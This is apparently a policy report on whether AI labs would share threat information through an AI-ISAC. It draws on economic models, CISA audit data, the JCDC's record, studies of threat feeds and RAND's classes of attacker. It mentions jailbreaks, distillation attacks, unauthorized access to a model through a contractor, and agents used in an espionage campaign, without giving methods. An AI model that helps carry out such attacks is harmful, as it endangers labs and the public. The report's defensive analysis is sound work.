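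Gordon and colleagues proved a more general version of this result: unless something rewards sharing, the only stable outcome is that nobody shares. (The printed proposition has a sign the wrong way round, but the proof and the text agree that a firm's costs rise with its own sharing.)

Sharing doesn't always improve security in their model either. The effect depends on how well one firm's information substitutes for another's spending. In one numerical example, a firm that received information cut its spending so much that its risk of a breach rose slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent, while in another the risk fell.

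The economists also suggested that the sharing body charge each member for the losses other members suffered from breaches and pay every member a fixed rebate, so that a firm that withheld information would pay for the damage. The body would have to verify those losses, which would be very hard in the case of AI labs because nobody has a reliable price for stolen model weights.

The little evidence available at the time was discouraging. In a 2002 survey the economists cited, about 48 percent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it told an ISAC. But ISACs were new, and many of the companies may not have had one to report to.

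### When rivals gain from sharing

Customers are missing from that account. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added them and got a more hopeful answer. Two firms sell competing products. They first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. These choices shift the demand for firm 1's product by:

B₁ = t₁ − k·t₂ + d·s₂·t₂ − g(s₁, s₂)

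Here t is a firm's investment in security and s is the fraction of its information it shares. Firm 1 attracts customers by investing in security (t₁) and loses some when its rival, firm 2, invests (k·t₂). Customers also have more confidence in firm 1 if it receives useful information from firm 2 (d·s₂·t₂). The last term, g, is the demand firm 1 loses because its own reports might leak.

Sharing information directly reduces demand for firm 1's own product, but firm 1 can still benefit through higher prices. Its information makes firm 2's product more attractive, so firm 2 can raise its price instead of competing harder for customers, which lets firm 1 charge more too. This benefit is greatest for firms with very similar products, because they have the most to lose from a price war, so competition can make sharing more valuable.

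Gal-Or and Ghose also found that larger firms gain more from sharing, and that sharing and security investment can reinforce each other. When one firm does more of either, its rival's best response is to do more of both. In the two-lab illustration, Lab 1 would keep contributing if less intense competition from Lab 2 raised Lab 1's profits by more than $15 million, after subtracting the cost of possible leaks.

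In the model, firms share nothing unless sharing makes customers more willing to buy. A bank might buy more AI services if it knew that labs warned each other about attacks, but nobody appears to have measured such an effect. The mechanism would also be awkward to defend to antitrust officials, because part of the reward for sharing is higher prices.

Labs again have an incentive to withhold information if sharing it lowers a rival's cost of serving each customer, because the rival can then cut its prices. Screening prompts for misuse gets more expensive as traffic grows, whereas protecting model weights costs roughly the same however many customers a lab has. If the economic model is right, labs should be more willing to warn each other about people trying to steal model weights than to share a cheaper way of screening prompts.

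Both firms also share more when one commits first and the other can respond. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had this effect on other labs when they published jailbreaks and threat reports in 2025.

Neither paper tested its model on data, and both called for studies of what ISAC members actually share. The most detailed public record since then comes from a federal government service.

### What happened to Automated Indicator Sharing

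To carry out the 2015 Act, CISA set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, a service through which computers exchange threat indicators. AIS is free and the Act protects what companies send, which removed two common reasons for not joining. In a January 2016 memorandum, the White House also told federal agencies to take part and to set aside the resources for it.

The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The indicator counts include defensive measures, such as detection rules.

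| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
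| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general examined the decline of CISA's threat sharing system in a September 2024 audit. Participation fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the number of indicators fell by 93 percent, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

The yearly figures show that the declines in participants and indicators were largely separate. In 2021 AIS lost half of its participants but only 18 percent of its indicators, so most of those who left can't have been sending much. In 2022 it lost just 15 more participants, but the number of indicators fell by 92 percent.

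The second fall happened mainly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped contributing. It had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into AIS. The inspector general didn't name the agency. AIS's collection for federal users shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

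The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's failure to recruit and keep them. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organization learned about the service only through its own research. But the pause can't explain the largest drop in participation, which came the year before. Earlier neglect of recruitment may have contributed to that drop, since DHS OIG (2017) had already asked for more outreach.

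The recovery in 2024 left CISA just as dependent on one contributor, though a different one. A cybersecurity platform that passes on data from its customers joined in March, and by the end of the year it had supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million, not much more than in 2023.

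Even while AIS was growing, most participants used it to receive indicators, not to share them. DHS OIG (2020) attributes the limited improvement in the quality of the information partly to the small number of participants who shared indicators.

CISA officials gave the auditors several reasons why federal agencies limit what they share. Some agencies don't want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders, and some think they have nothing original to offer. Others will share only with fellow agencies. Much less is known about companies' reasons. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, all in the private sector. Those they interviewed found AIS useful, but satisfied users were probably the most likely to reply.

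The problems with AIS apply more to sharing bulk indicators than to the reports labs would write for each other. One good description of how an attacker reaches model weights could be more useful than a million internet addresses. Still, AIS shows that free membership and legal protection don't guarantee contributions, and that even an instruction from the White House may not keep agencies involved.

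### Free members and paying members

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, began receiving federal money in 2005. According to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), CISA ended a $10 million partnership in 2025 with the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the MS-ISAC, and the center decided to start charging for membership.

The MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding ended. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a loss of about 70 percent, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). All 56 states and territories had been members, but only 23 remained. Fewer than 5,618 organizations chose to pay, because 2,895 of the remaining members were covered by statewide memberships that 15 states had bought.

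Most of the members that left probably had too little money or had already set their budgets for the year. Washington State blamed a deficit. But Kentucky told Cybersecurity Dive that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment".

The supply of threat data fell much less than the membership. The MS-ISAC still collected data from roughly 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, with only slight declines, probably because relatively few members supplied most of the data and those members stayed. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the federal government had funded only about 200 of the sensors, and members had bought the rest. A government that has bought its own sensor has more reason to pay for a service that uses it.

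These accounts of the data come from the organization selling memberships, but they are at least plausible, because sensors send data automatically, without an employee having to decide to write a report. AI labs could similarly automate the sharing of account patterns, but a person would have to write up a dangerous capability or a suspected insider.

The financial sector's ISAC, which opened in 1999, has grown to thousands of member firms around the world without ever depending on free membership. Its dues rise with the size of the member. Banks have more money than small towns, and fraud gives them a direct financial reason to want warnings. In 2014 the US banking agencies also recommended that financial institutions of all sizes join. The center's growth shows that companies will pay for a service they value, with some official encouragement, but it doesn't show how many of them contribute.

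Frontier labs' budgets are much closer to those of large banks than small towns, so dues wouldn't keep them out. Any subsidy for smaller members could disappear, as the MS-ISAC's did when Homeland Security suspended its funding. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer described that funding as "congressionally-mandated" in a May letter (Senate Democrats, 2026).

### How the labs' position differs

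There are few frontier labs, so it is easier to notice when one stops sharing. In the illustration, Lab 1 gained $15 million when it stopped sharing, but only while Lab 2 continued. If Lab 2 noticed after a year and stopped too, Lab 1 would lose $30 million every year from then on, because it would spend $90 million a year instead of $60 million.

The same threat wouldn't have worked in AIS, which had 304 participants at its peak and hides the identity of contributors. Among six labs, whose security staff may know each other, a member that never contributed would be easy to notice. But a lab could send routine reports and keep its best information to itself without the others being able to tell.

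Close rivalry discourages sharing some kinds of information more than others. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that one firm profits when another suffers a breach, and noted that it alone would give firms a reason not to share. A lab whose rival has an embarrassing safety failure may pick up the rival's customers. It gains much less when a foreign competitor copies the rival's model, because the copy may soon compete with the lab's own model. Rivalry should therefore do little to discourage labs from sharing information about distillation attacks, but much more to discourage them from describing flaws in their own products or the abilities of unreleased models.

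The labs' large security teams also help, because they can investigate an attack and write it up, which some federal agencies in AIS felt unable to do. The labs also run services that attackers use, so they see activity that no bank or utility can. But a lab with good intelligence of its own has less need for anyone else's.

The largest labs may be reluctant to admit smaller ones. Suppose that Lab 2 in the illustration would spend only $50 million by itself, while Lab 1 would still spend $90 million. If each shares half of its information, Lab 1 saves about $3 million and Lab 2 saves about $43 million. A real lab wouldn't cut its budget so drastically, but a lab with a big security team should expect to give a smaller lab more than it gets back. It might accept this if a theft from the smaller lab would also hurt the larger one, for example by leading to strict new regulation of the whole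 industry.

The strongest reason to contribute is probably that developers face the same attackers. Groups that try to steal from one American lab are likely to try the others, and Anthropic has said that other companies' observations made it more certain who was behind some distillation campaigns. A lab that shares what it has seen of such a campaign can quickly get something useful back.

### Who belongs to what

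The Forum's sharing agreement and the White House accord of September 2026 each cover six companies, but only four companies are in both.

| Company | Forum sharing agreement | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes |

The most important American developer outside the Forum is xAI. Nvidia is also outside it, although it develops open models and supplies the chips most labs depend on. Amazon and Microsoft, the two Forum members missing from the accord, both develop models and host other developers' models in their clouds.

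Neither list includes Thinking Machines Lab, the French developer Mistral, or any Chinese developer. American labs would be unlikely to invite the Chinese companies they accuse of distillation. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and others make some of the most widely used open models and may learn about jailbreaks and misuse that American labs would want to know about.

The accord does not require members to share threat information, but xAI and Nvidia joined it voluntarily at the White House's request, which makes them more likely to join an AI-ISAC. They have shown less interest in an agreement that their competitors run.

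### What a small group gains and risks

A small group has advantages. Six companies can negotiate one set of legal terms and check each other's security, and a jailbreak shared among them is less likely to leak. Every member probably has something to offer. A warning has to reach only five other companies, so the contributor can call them and find out whether it helped.

The danger is that the sharing depends heavily on each member. If all six labs contributed equally, one withdrawal would remove a sixth of the reports, and it would remove more if the lab that left had contributed more than the others. Nobody outside the Forum knows how evenly its members contribute. Anthropic has published more about distillation than any other member, which may mean that it also contributes more in private, or only that it is more willing to publish.

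Other members might then share less as well. Firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model share more when a rival does, and for the same reason they would cut back when a rival does. AIS participants never had such close ties to each other, yet losing one agency still removed most of the service's data.

One leak could make a lab leave. In January 2003, the security company Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, the reporting center that now handles flaws for Gold Eagle, claiming that CERT had passed the company's vulnerability reports to outsiders, including potential competitors. A lab might react the same way if its jailbreaks leaked from a shared repository.

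Several labs might also withdraw at once. The antitrust lawsuit filed in September names three of the Forum's six members. If a judge's ruling worried their lawyers, all three could suspend their contributions in the same week, even if they still trusted each other. A group with hundreds of members in different industries would be less vulnerable to a single court ruling.

If a lab withdrew, security staff could still warn people they know at other labs, as happened with the 2024 tip to OpenAI. But informal warnings depend on someone knowing whom to call, and a lab that left for legal reasons might forbid those calls too.

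### What to expect from an AI-ISAC

If Homeland Security opened a voluntary AI-ISAC with legal protection like the 2015 Act's, most of the big labs would probably join. A reasonable estimate is an 80 percent chance that at least five of the Forum's six members would do so within a year. Membership would require little of them, might bring them government intelligence, and would avoid an argument with an administration that buys their products and may regulate them. Smaller developers would have even more to gain from the center's warnings.

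Regular contributions are much less certain. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that most of those labs would often send the center important information they hadn't already published or given to someone else. A lab with an urgent warning can already send it to its five peers through the Forum, so it might see little benefit in writing a second version for a government-led center.

Contributions would probably also be uneven, with two or three labs supplying most of the useful reports. To test this prediction without revealing any secrets, the center would only need to publish each year how many members had sent at least one report and what share of the reports came from the largest contributor.

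## Would useful information flow in time?

Members of an AI-ISAC might learn little from it even if every lab contributed regularly. For example, a lab could send the center a weekly list of internet addresses that other members already block or that attackers abandoned a month ago.

### Four measures of useful flow

A center can easily count its members and alerts, but these counts don't measure whether anyone learned something they could use. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) judges participation in sharing groups by the quality of what members send, based on its correctness, relevance, utility, uniqueness and timeliness. Relevance and utility are hard to separate in practice because both depend on what the recipient can do with the information, so combining them leaves four measures.

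| Measure | Definition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Share of items that the recipient didn't already have | A lab receives a jailbreak that it blocked last month |
| Accuracy | Share of items that are true | A suspected distiller's accounts belong to a university class |
| Context for action | Share of items that the recipient can use without further research | An alert warns that hackers are targeting AI companies but doesn't explain how |
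| Delay | Median time from the first sighting until the recipient can use the information | A phishing address arrives after the attackers have dropped it |

*Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) proposes a score for delay. A company takes the median number of hours between an outside observation and when its own staff have the information, then divides its target by that number. A company that wants information within 24 hours but has a median delay of 72 scores 33 out of 100. However, a center that starts counting when a report reaches its inbox will record a short delay even if the sender's lawyers held the report for three weeks.

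Two imaginary centers show how little the number of alerts reveals. Each percentage below applies to the alerts that passed the tests above it.

| | Center A | Center B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent in a year | 10,000 | 100 |
| New to the recipient | 10% | 70% |
| Accurate | 80% | 95% |
| Enough context to act on | 25% | 90% |
| In time | 20% | 80% |
| Useful alerts | 40 | 48 |

Center B sends 1 percent as many alerts as Center A but a greater number of useful ones. Its members spend time on 52 useless alerts, compared with 9,960 at Center A. Because the volume of alerts doesn't measure their usefulness, the 93 percent fall in Automated Indicator Sharing's volume between 2020 and 2022 can't show how much protection its users lost.

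### What agencies and companies told GAO

In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the government exchanges threat information with infrastructure operators. GAO interviewed officials at 14 federal agencies, including CISA and the FBI, and at seven outside bodies. Two were ISACs, one for electricity and one for state and local governments. The other five were councils that represent infrastructure operators or local governments.

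The interviewers asked open questions about what helped or hindered sharing and sorted the answers into categories. Six obstacles each came up in interviews with at least a third of the 21 organizations.

| Obstacle | Federal agencies (of 14) | Outside bodies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money or staff | 8 | 5 |
| Secrecy rules that keep information from companies | 9 | 4 |
| Warnings that arrive late | 7 | 3 |
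| Too few voluntary reports from companies | 9 | 0 |
| Information too vague to act on | 5 | 4 |
| Weak ties between agencies and companies | 6 | 2 |

Agencies and outside bodies were each more likely to complain about what they failed to receive. Nine agencies said companies volunteered too little information, but none of the outside bodies raised this. CISA officials said they received very few incident reports through their reporting system. More than half of the outside bodies, but only about a third of the agencies, said the information contained nothing to act on. Officials at one council found federal bulletins vague and wanted specific indicators and advice on how to use them.

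In the clearest example of delay, the FBI took five months to share information about phishing emails sent to election officials in October 2021. Officials at the health department and the Food and Drug Administration said that CISA and the FBI might take weeks to tell them about an incident in their own sector. The health officials partly blamed the 2015 Act, which gives companies an extra reason to report to Homeland Security rather than to the agency that knows their industry. An AI lab might report to Homeland Security for the same reason, and the Commerce Department's AI specialists would then hear about the attack secondhand.

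Staff at the Transportation Security Administration sometimes read in a classified report that hackers had targeted a transportation company, but they couldn't warn the company without knowing its name. Intelligence agencies had hidden the name to protect Americans' privacy, and the staff had trouble getting it.

GAO counted how many organizations mentioned each obstacle, but did not measure how often it occurred or how much harm it did. The five-month delay is one case and may have been unusually bad. Still, in the interviews, the recipients and many of the senders said the information often came too late or was too vague.

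A review by the intelligence community's inspector general was more favorable. It found that agencies shared threat information "in a timely and adequate manner", as GAO later reported. According to Government Executive's *Watchdog finds ‘sufficient’ cyber threat sharing at agencies, but barriers remain* (2024), the review covered 2021 and 2022, which include the five months when election officials were waiting for the FBI. The review examined how agencies carried out the 2015 Act, and an agency can follow the Act's procedures and still send a warning too late for the people who need it.

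GAO asked the National Cyber Director to define how to measure the results of the government's sharing initiatives, and asked CISA to compare its many sharing methods and decide whether to retire any. Neither had fully done so by the latest update on GAO's website. In September 2025 CISA submitted agendas and notes from its monthly classified briefings, but GAO found no evidence that CISA had compared the briefings with its other methods. An AI-ISAC would add another method to a mix that nobody has fully assessed.

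### CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

The closest federal model for an AI-ISAC is CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which started in 2021 and includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did well in its first big emergency that December, when attackers began to exploit Log4Shell, a flaw in a software library used in a huge number of products. JCDC members pooled indicators of the attacks. The emergency suited the group because many members were exposed to the same public flaw, so they shared an interest in responding quickly and had little to hide from each other.

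Routine work went less well. In early 2024, five outside security professionals told Politico that they and many colleagues had stopped contributing or cut back (*Washington recruited private hackers for help. Far-right pressure is pushing them away*). One senior analyst said CISA had taken months to pass on a tip about an imminent ransomware attack, and by then the victim had already been hit. The analyst's company now takes such tips elsewhere. A former CISA official said only about a dozen of the roughly 200 agency staff working in the JCDC were technical specialists. Others said its lawyers and policy staff could manage relationships with big companies but struggled to analyze the tips that members posted in a shared Slack channel.

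Politico couldn't confirm the story of the late tip because the analyst wouldn't name the victim or give dates. Some contributors also withdrew for a reason unrelated to speed. They feared harassment if people associated them with CISA, which conservative critics were accusing of censorship. Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, replied that the agency hadn't noticed a significant drop in participation and that technical experts from its other teams regularly helped. He also defended the JCDC's long-term planning with companies and other agencies.

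Later that year, CISA's own advisory committee interviewed members and reached conclusions close to the critics'. It unanimously recommended that the JCDC focus on active and potential incidents instead of policy, publish clear criteria for membership, and improve how it finds the right partners for each situation, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, conceded that the government had not always been responsive or added value. The JCDC had these problems even though it had more than 300 member organizations by then.

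Outside researchers also blamed the bureaucracy around the JCDC. The Institute for Security and Technology found that institutional problems could confuse participants and hamper sharing (Livesay 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*). A 2024 bill in Congress would have required CISA to write a charter for the JCDC and set measures of its performance, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that called the JCDC's early achievements notable (FDD 2024). CISA's page *JCDC Success Stories* describes joint alerts, playbooks and faster updates to its catalog of exploited flaws. These are real products, but a list of them doesn't show how many recipients learned something new.

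The JCDC has at least practiced for AI incidents. CISA ran two exercises with its partners, and in the second, AI companies helped test a draft of its AI playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. There appears to be no public account of anyone using the finished playbook in a real AI incident.

### CISA's condition in 2026

The JCDC has lost much of its staff since those assessments. In July 2025 a contract with the consulting firm ICF expired, and the number of the firm's contractors working for the group fell from more than 100 to ten, people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. The contractors had arranged meetings, written memos and maintained relations with more than 100 federal agencies, and the JCDC had only a few employees of its own to do this work. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect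 on its operations but declined to describe them. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that another contract lapsed that month, which reduced analysis of sensor data from power plants, hospitals and water treatment facilities and could delay the discovery of attacks.

CISA denied that its defenses had weakened. Its public affairs director told the Daily Herald that the agency was "accelerating intelligence sharing". CISA hasn't published the figures on delays needed to check this claim.

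CISA has begun some rebuilding. In September 2026 about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, and the agency was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). But CISA wanted generalists who could switch between subjects (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). That makes sense for a small agency, but generalists would need help to judge whether a new jailbreak was serious. CISA's October strategic plan promised deeper partnerships (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). But the president's 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from the agency, which could lead to 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect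 U.S. elections*).

As of April 2026, CISA also lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute could use, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Analysts who can't use a model will struggle to check a lab's warning about it or explain the danger to a water utility.

Sharing also suffered after Homeland Security ended CIPAC's private meetings with companies. The oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until the legal protections returned, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). The department announced CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026. CISA's director now has the final say over who joins the councils, whereas industries used to choose their own representatives. FDD thinks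 this could let CISA bring people together faster in an emergency, but warns that companies will share less if they don't trust how members are chosen. Labs could use the councils to talk with officials, though a council that meets occasionally would be a poor way to send an urgent warning.

### What studies of threat data found

The complaints about federal sharing come from interviews. Researchers have measured novelty, accuracy and delay more directly in commercial and public threat data, where they can compare indicators from different sources.

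Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading paid threat intelligence services in *A different cup of TI?* (2020). For 22 hacking groups that both vendors tracked, the average overlap between their indicators was 2.5 to 4.0 percent. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other on average.

This small overlap means that almost everything in a second paid feed is new to a customer who already has one, although *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites it as a sign that paid feeds add little coverage. More worryingly, the overlap suggests that both vendors miss a lot. Suppose each lists 1,000 indicators for a group and 30 appear on both lists. The first vendor has then found 3 percent of what the second found. If the two search independently, the first has probably found only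 about 3 percent of everything the group uses. The true figure may be higher, because vendors with customers in different countries would see different attacks by the same group. Even so, the result suggests that a single lab sees a small part of what a hacking group does, and that other labs could tell it a great deal.

The 2026 study also found that free sources can provide good coverage. Public reports from large security companies ranked first, with 29.6 percentage points. With those reports removed, alerts from the government's US-CERT ranked first, with 27.8 percent. The government can evidently publish information that defenders need, even if some warnings arrive late.

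Buying more feeds can slow analysts down. Organizations use an average of 7.7 threat intelligence providers, according to research that *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) summarizes, and the combined indicators can set off so many false alarms that analysts respond too slowly to real attacks. A comparison of public and private feeds by Li and colleagues, which *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) describes, also found little overlap and many false positives. Indicators that no other feed has are therefore of limited value unless they are also accurate.

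Checking shared information for accuracy can filter out what is new. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group formed during the pandemic that had more than 4,000 members and published a public blocklist of malicious web domains. Before adding a domain that a member had submitted, the coalition checked it with VirusTotal, a service that runs files and addresses through many security companies' scanners. This kept false alarms low but also excluded many of the members' own discoveries, because a new malicious site may not have triggered any scanners yet. As a result, the coalition mostly republished what the security industry already had.

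Existing systems for detecting abuse had already detected 58.4 percent of the domains on the list when the coalition added them. They had detected only 25.1 percent of the domains related to COVID-19, but those domains made up just 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the list. Every 1,000 entries therefore included perhaps 10 to 27 new domains related to COVID-19, the subject the coalition was formed to address. An AI-ISAC that covered every attack made with AI could similarly end up with a few valuable reports from labs among thousands of ordinary phishing addresses.

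Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, asked more broadly whether sharing helps. They collected about 6 million records from ten public sources, all in STIX, the standard format for machine-readable threat data. Web addresses and signatures of malicious files made up more than 90 percent of the records. About 72 percent of the web addresses appeared no later than the day VirusTotal first had them, but file signatures were much slower to appear.

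The records did worse on accuracy and context. Jin and colleagues found errors in 19 percent of the records that described attackers, and only 0.09 percent of the indicator records included a rule for detecting an attack. A company with its own analysts can write the missing rule, but a small utility probably can't. The data came from public sources, so they may understate the quality of what a closed group shares. Members of a small group can ask the sender questions, and the sender has a reputation to protect.

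### What would flow among AI developers

The table below gives estimates for a sharing body whose members include the large labs and some smaller developers. The estimates assume legal protection similar to the 2015 Act's. Each delay starts when the sender first notices the threat.

| Information | Sender's cost | Recipient's gain | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Low to moderate: reveals a flaw in the sender's own model | High if the method works on several models | Days, or weeks if the sender fixes its own model first |
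| Distillation accounts | Moderate: lawyers must review customer data | High if the same operators use the recipient's service | Days for patterns of behavior, one to three weeks for account details |
| Phishing indicators | Very low | Low to moderate, since filters already block many of them | Minutes to a day |
| Intrusions under investigation | High: reveals weaknesses and could alert the intruder | Very high if the same group is inside the recipient's network | Weeks to months for a full account, days for a few indicators |
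| Insider cases | High: a wrong accusation could ruin a career and lead to a lawsuit | Low on average, but very high if the person applies to the recipient | Months for a general description, probably never for a name |
| Classified warnings | High: could expose how an agency got the information | Potentially very high, but few employees have clearance to read them | Weeks to months, or days in an emergency |

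The information labs share fastest would mostly be the least valuable. Phishing indicators are easy to share because they reveal almost nothing about the lab sharing them, but large email providers will often have seen them already. Details of a break-in would be much more useful to other labs, but the affected lab would have strong reasons to wait before sharing them. Its staff may not yet understand what happened, and the FBI may ask them to keep quiet while it watches the intruder.

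Sharing information about jailbreaks and distillation is more promising because recipients can tolerate some delay. A jailbreak keeps working until each developer fixes its own model, even if the attacker changes internet addresses, so a report that arrives after a week is still worth testing. The report also contains most of the context a recipient needs, since the recipient can test the prompt directly. Distillation campaigns can last for weeks, so a late warning can still help.

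How quickly information flows depends on its route as well as its type. The FBI's five-month delay involved phishing, the quickest item in the table. A lab that sends a suspicious address straight to five others can easily be faster, but that advantage disappears if an agency makes the address part of an investigation or clears a bulletin through several offices. Labs would therefore probably exchange information faster through the Frontier Model Forum than through a center led by Homeland Security. The center would be more useful to utilities and developers outside the Forum.

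An AI-ISAC's typical warning about jailbreaks, distillation or phishing has perhaps a 70 percent chance of reaching other labs while it is still useful. The chance is closer to 25 percent for intrusions under investigation and 20 percent for classified warnings. A center could improve the odds for intrusions by accepting short, uncertain reports at first. A lab might send three suspicious addresses on the second day, marked as unconfirmed, and explain the break-in a month later.

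### Whether AI would speed it up

Most of the evidence above predates the AI tools a new center would use. GAO published its review in 2023, and the main complaints about the JCDC date from early 2024. Today's models can read a long incident log, compare it with thousands of earlier reports and write a detection rule within minutes. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, argues that defenders need to analyze vulnerabilities and rank them for repair "at machine speed," according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Gold Eagle already automates the first sorting of reports, and an AI-ISAC could do the same.

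AI should help most with context. Officials told GAO that Automated Indicator Sharing wasn't tailored to their sectors and that some operators had only 10 to 15 employees, with few or no security specialists. A model could tailor one warning to each of a thousand utilities and list the affected equipment, which no staff of analysts could have done in 2023. It could also filter out jailbreaks that a recipient's model already resists, so more of the information each recipient gets would be new.

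Delay is harder to reduce, because people cause much of it. Suppose a lab takes three days to investigate an attack, five days to get approval from lawyers and executives, and one day to write a report. The center takes two days to check and sort the report, and the recipient takes a day to turn it into a detection rule, for a total of 12 days. If AI cuts the investigation to one day and every other step except approval to an hour each, the total falls to just over six days, five of which are spent waiting for approval.

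A model can help a company's lawyers by removing personal details and marking trade secrets, but someone at the company still has to accept the legal risk. Shane Barney, chief information security officer at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might hesitate to report flaws to Gold Eagle because they had few details about their legal protection. Faster software won't clarify those protections, and an intelligence agency would still have to decide whether to declassify a warning.

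Automation can also spread mistakes quickly. If one lab wrongly reports a customer as a distiller and the others ban matching accounts automatically, an innocent company could lose access to several leading models within minutes. Labs can safely automate tests of a shared jailbreak, because a false report only wastes some computing time. A person should still review account bans before they take effect, which adds some delay.

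Attackers are getting faster too. According to the Daily Herald, Anthropic reported in late 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese government had used its coding tool to build agents that ran most of an espionage campaign. If agents can break in and copy files in hours, even the six-day warning would arrive too late. Labs would save the most time by approving some kinds of information in advance. If the lawyers agreed once on what a report of attackers' addresses or account patterns could contain, security staff could send each new report without asking them again. In the example, this would cut the total from six days to a little over one.

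## Would sharing help against state attackers?

Even if a warning takes only one day to share, a lab must first notice the attack, and state attackers often go unnoticed for months or years. They can also change their tools before they attack the next lab. Criminals usually reuse a working method until it fails, but an intelligence service that badly wants one lab's secrets has the resources to build something new for that lab alone.

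### What state attackers want from labs

Model weights are the most obvious target. A government that copies them can run the model on its own computers, remove its safeguards and avoid most of the cost of developing it. But weights are huge files that a lab can keep on a few well-guarded systems.

Algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, are harder to guard than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. These secrets exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so an engineer could reveal one in conversation, which nobody could do with a model's weights.

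Some attackers only want to use a model. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at frontier developers, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the day its limited release began. No public evidence connects the group to a government, but a state attacker could take the same route.

A government might also want to sabotage a rival's AI program by corrupting training data, altering code or damaging data centers. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that states will have strong reasons to acquire models that can automate AI research, or to stop rivals from having them. Iranian drones have already struck Amazon data centers, as Johnson reported.

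### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussions of lab security use a ranking of attackers that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, a research organization. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Size of one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
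| OC2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Many state hacking groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public research, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

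Each class has a matching security level (SL). A lab at SL3 can probably stop a criminal gang or an insider, and one at SL4 most ordinary operations by leading state agencies. RAND says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a lab can't assume that it is too small to be the target of one.

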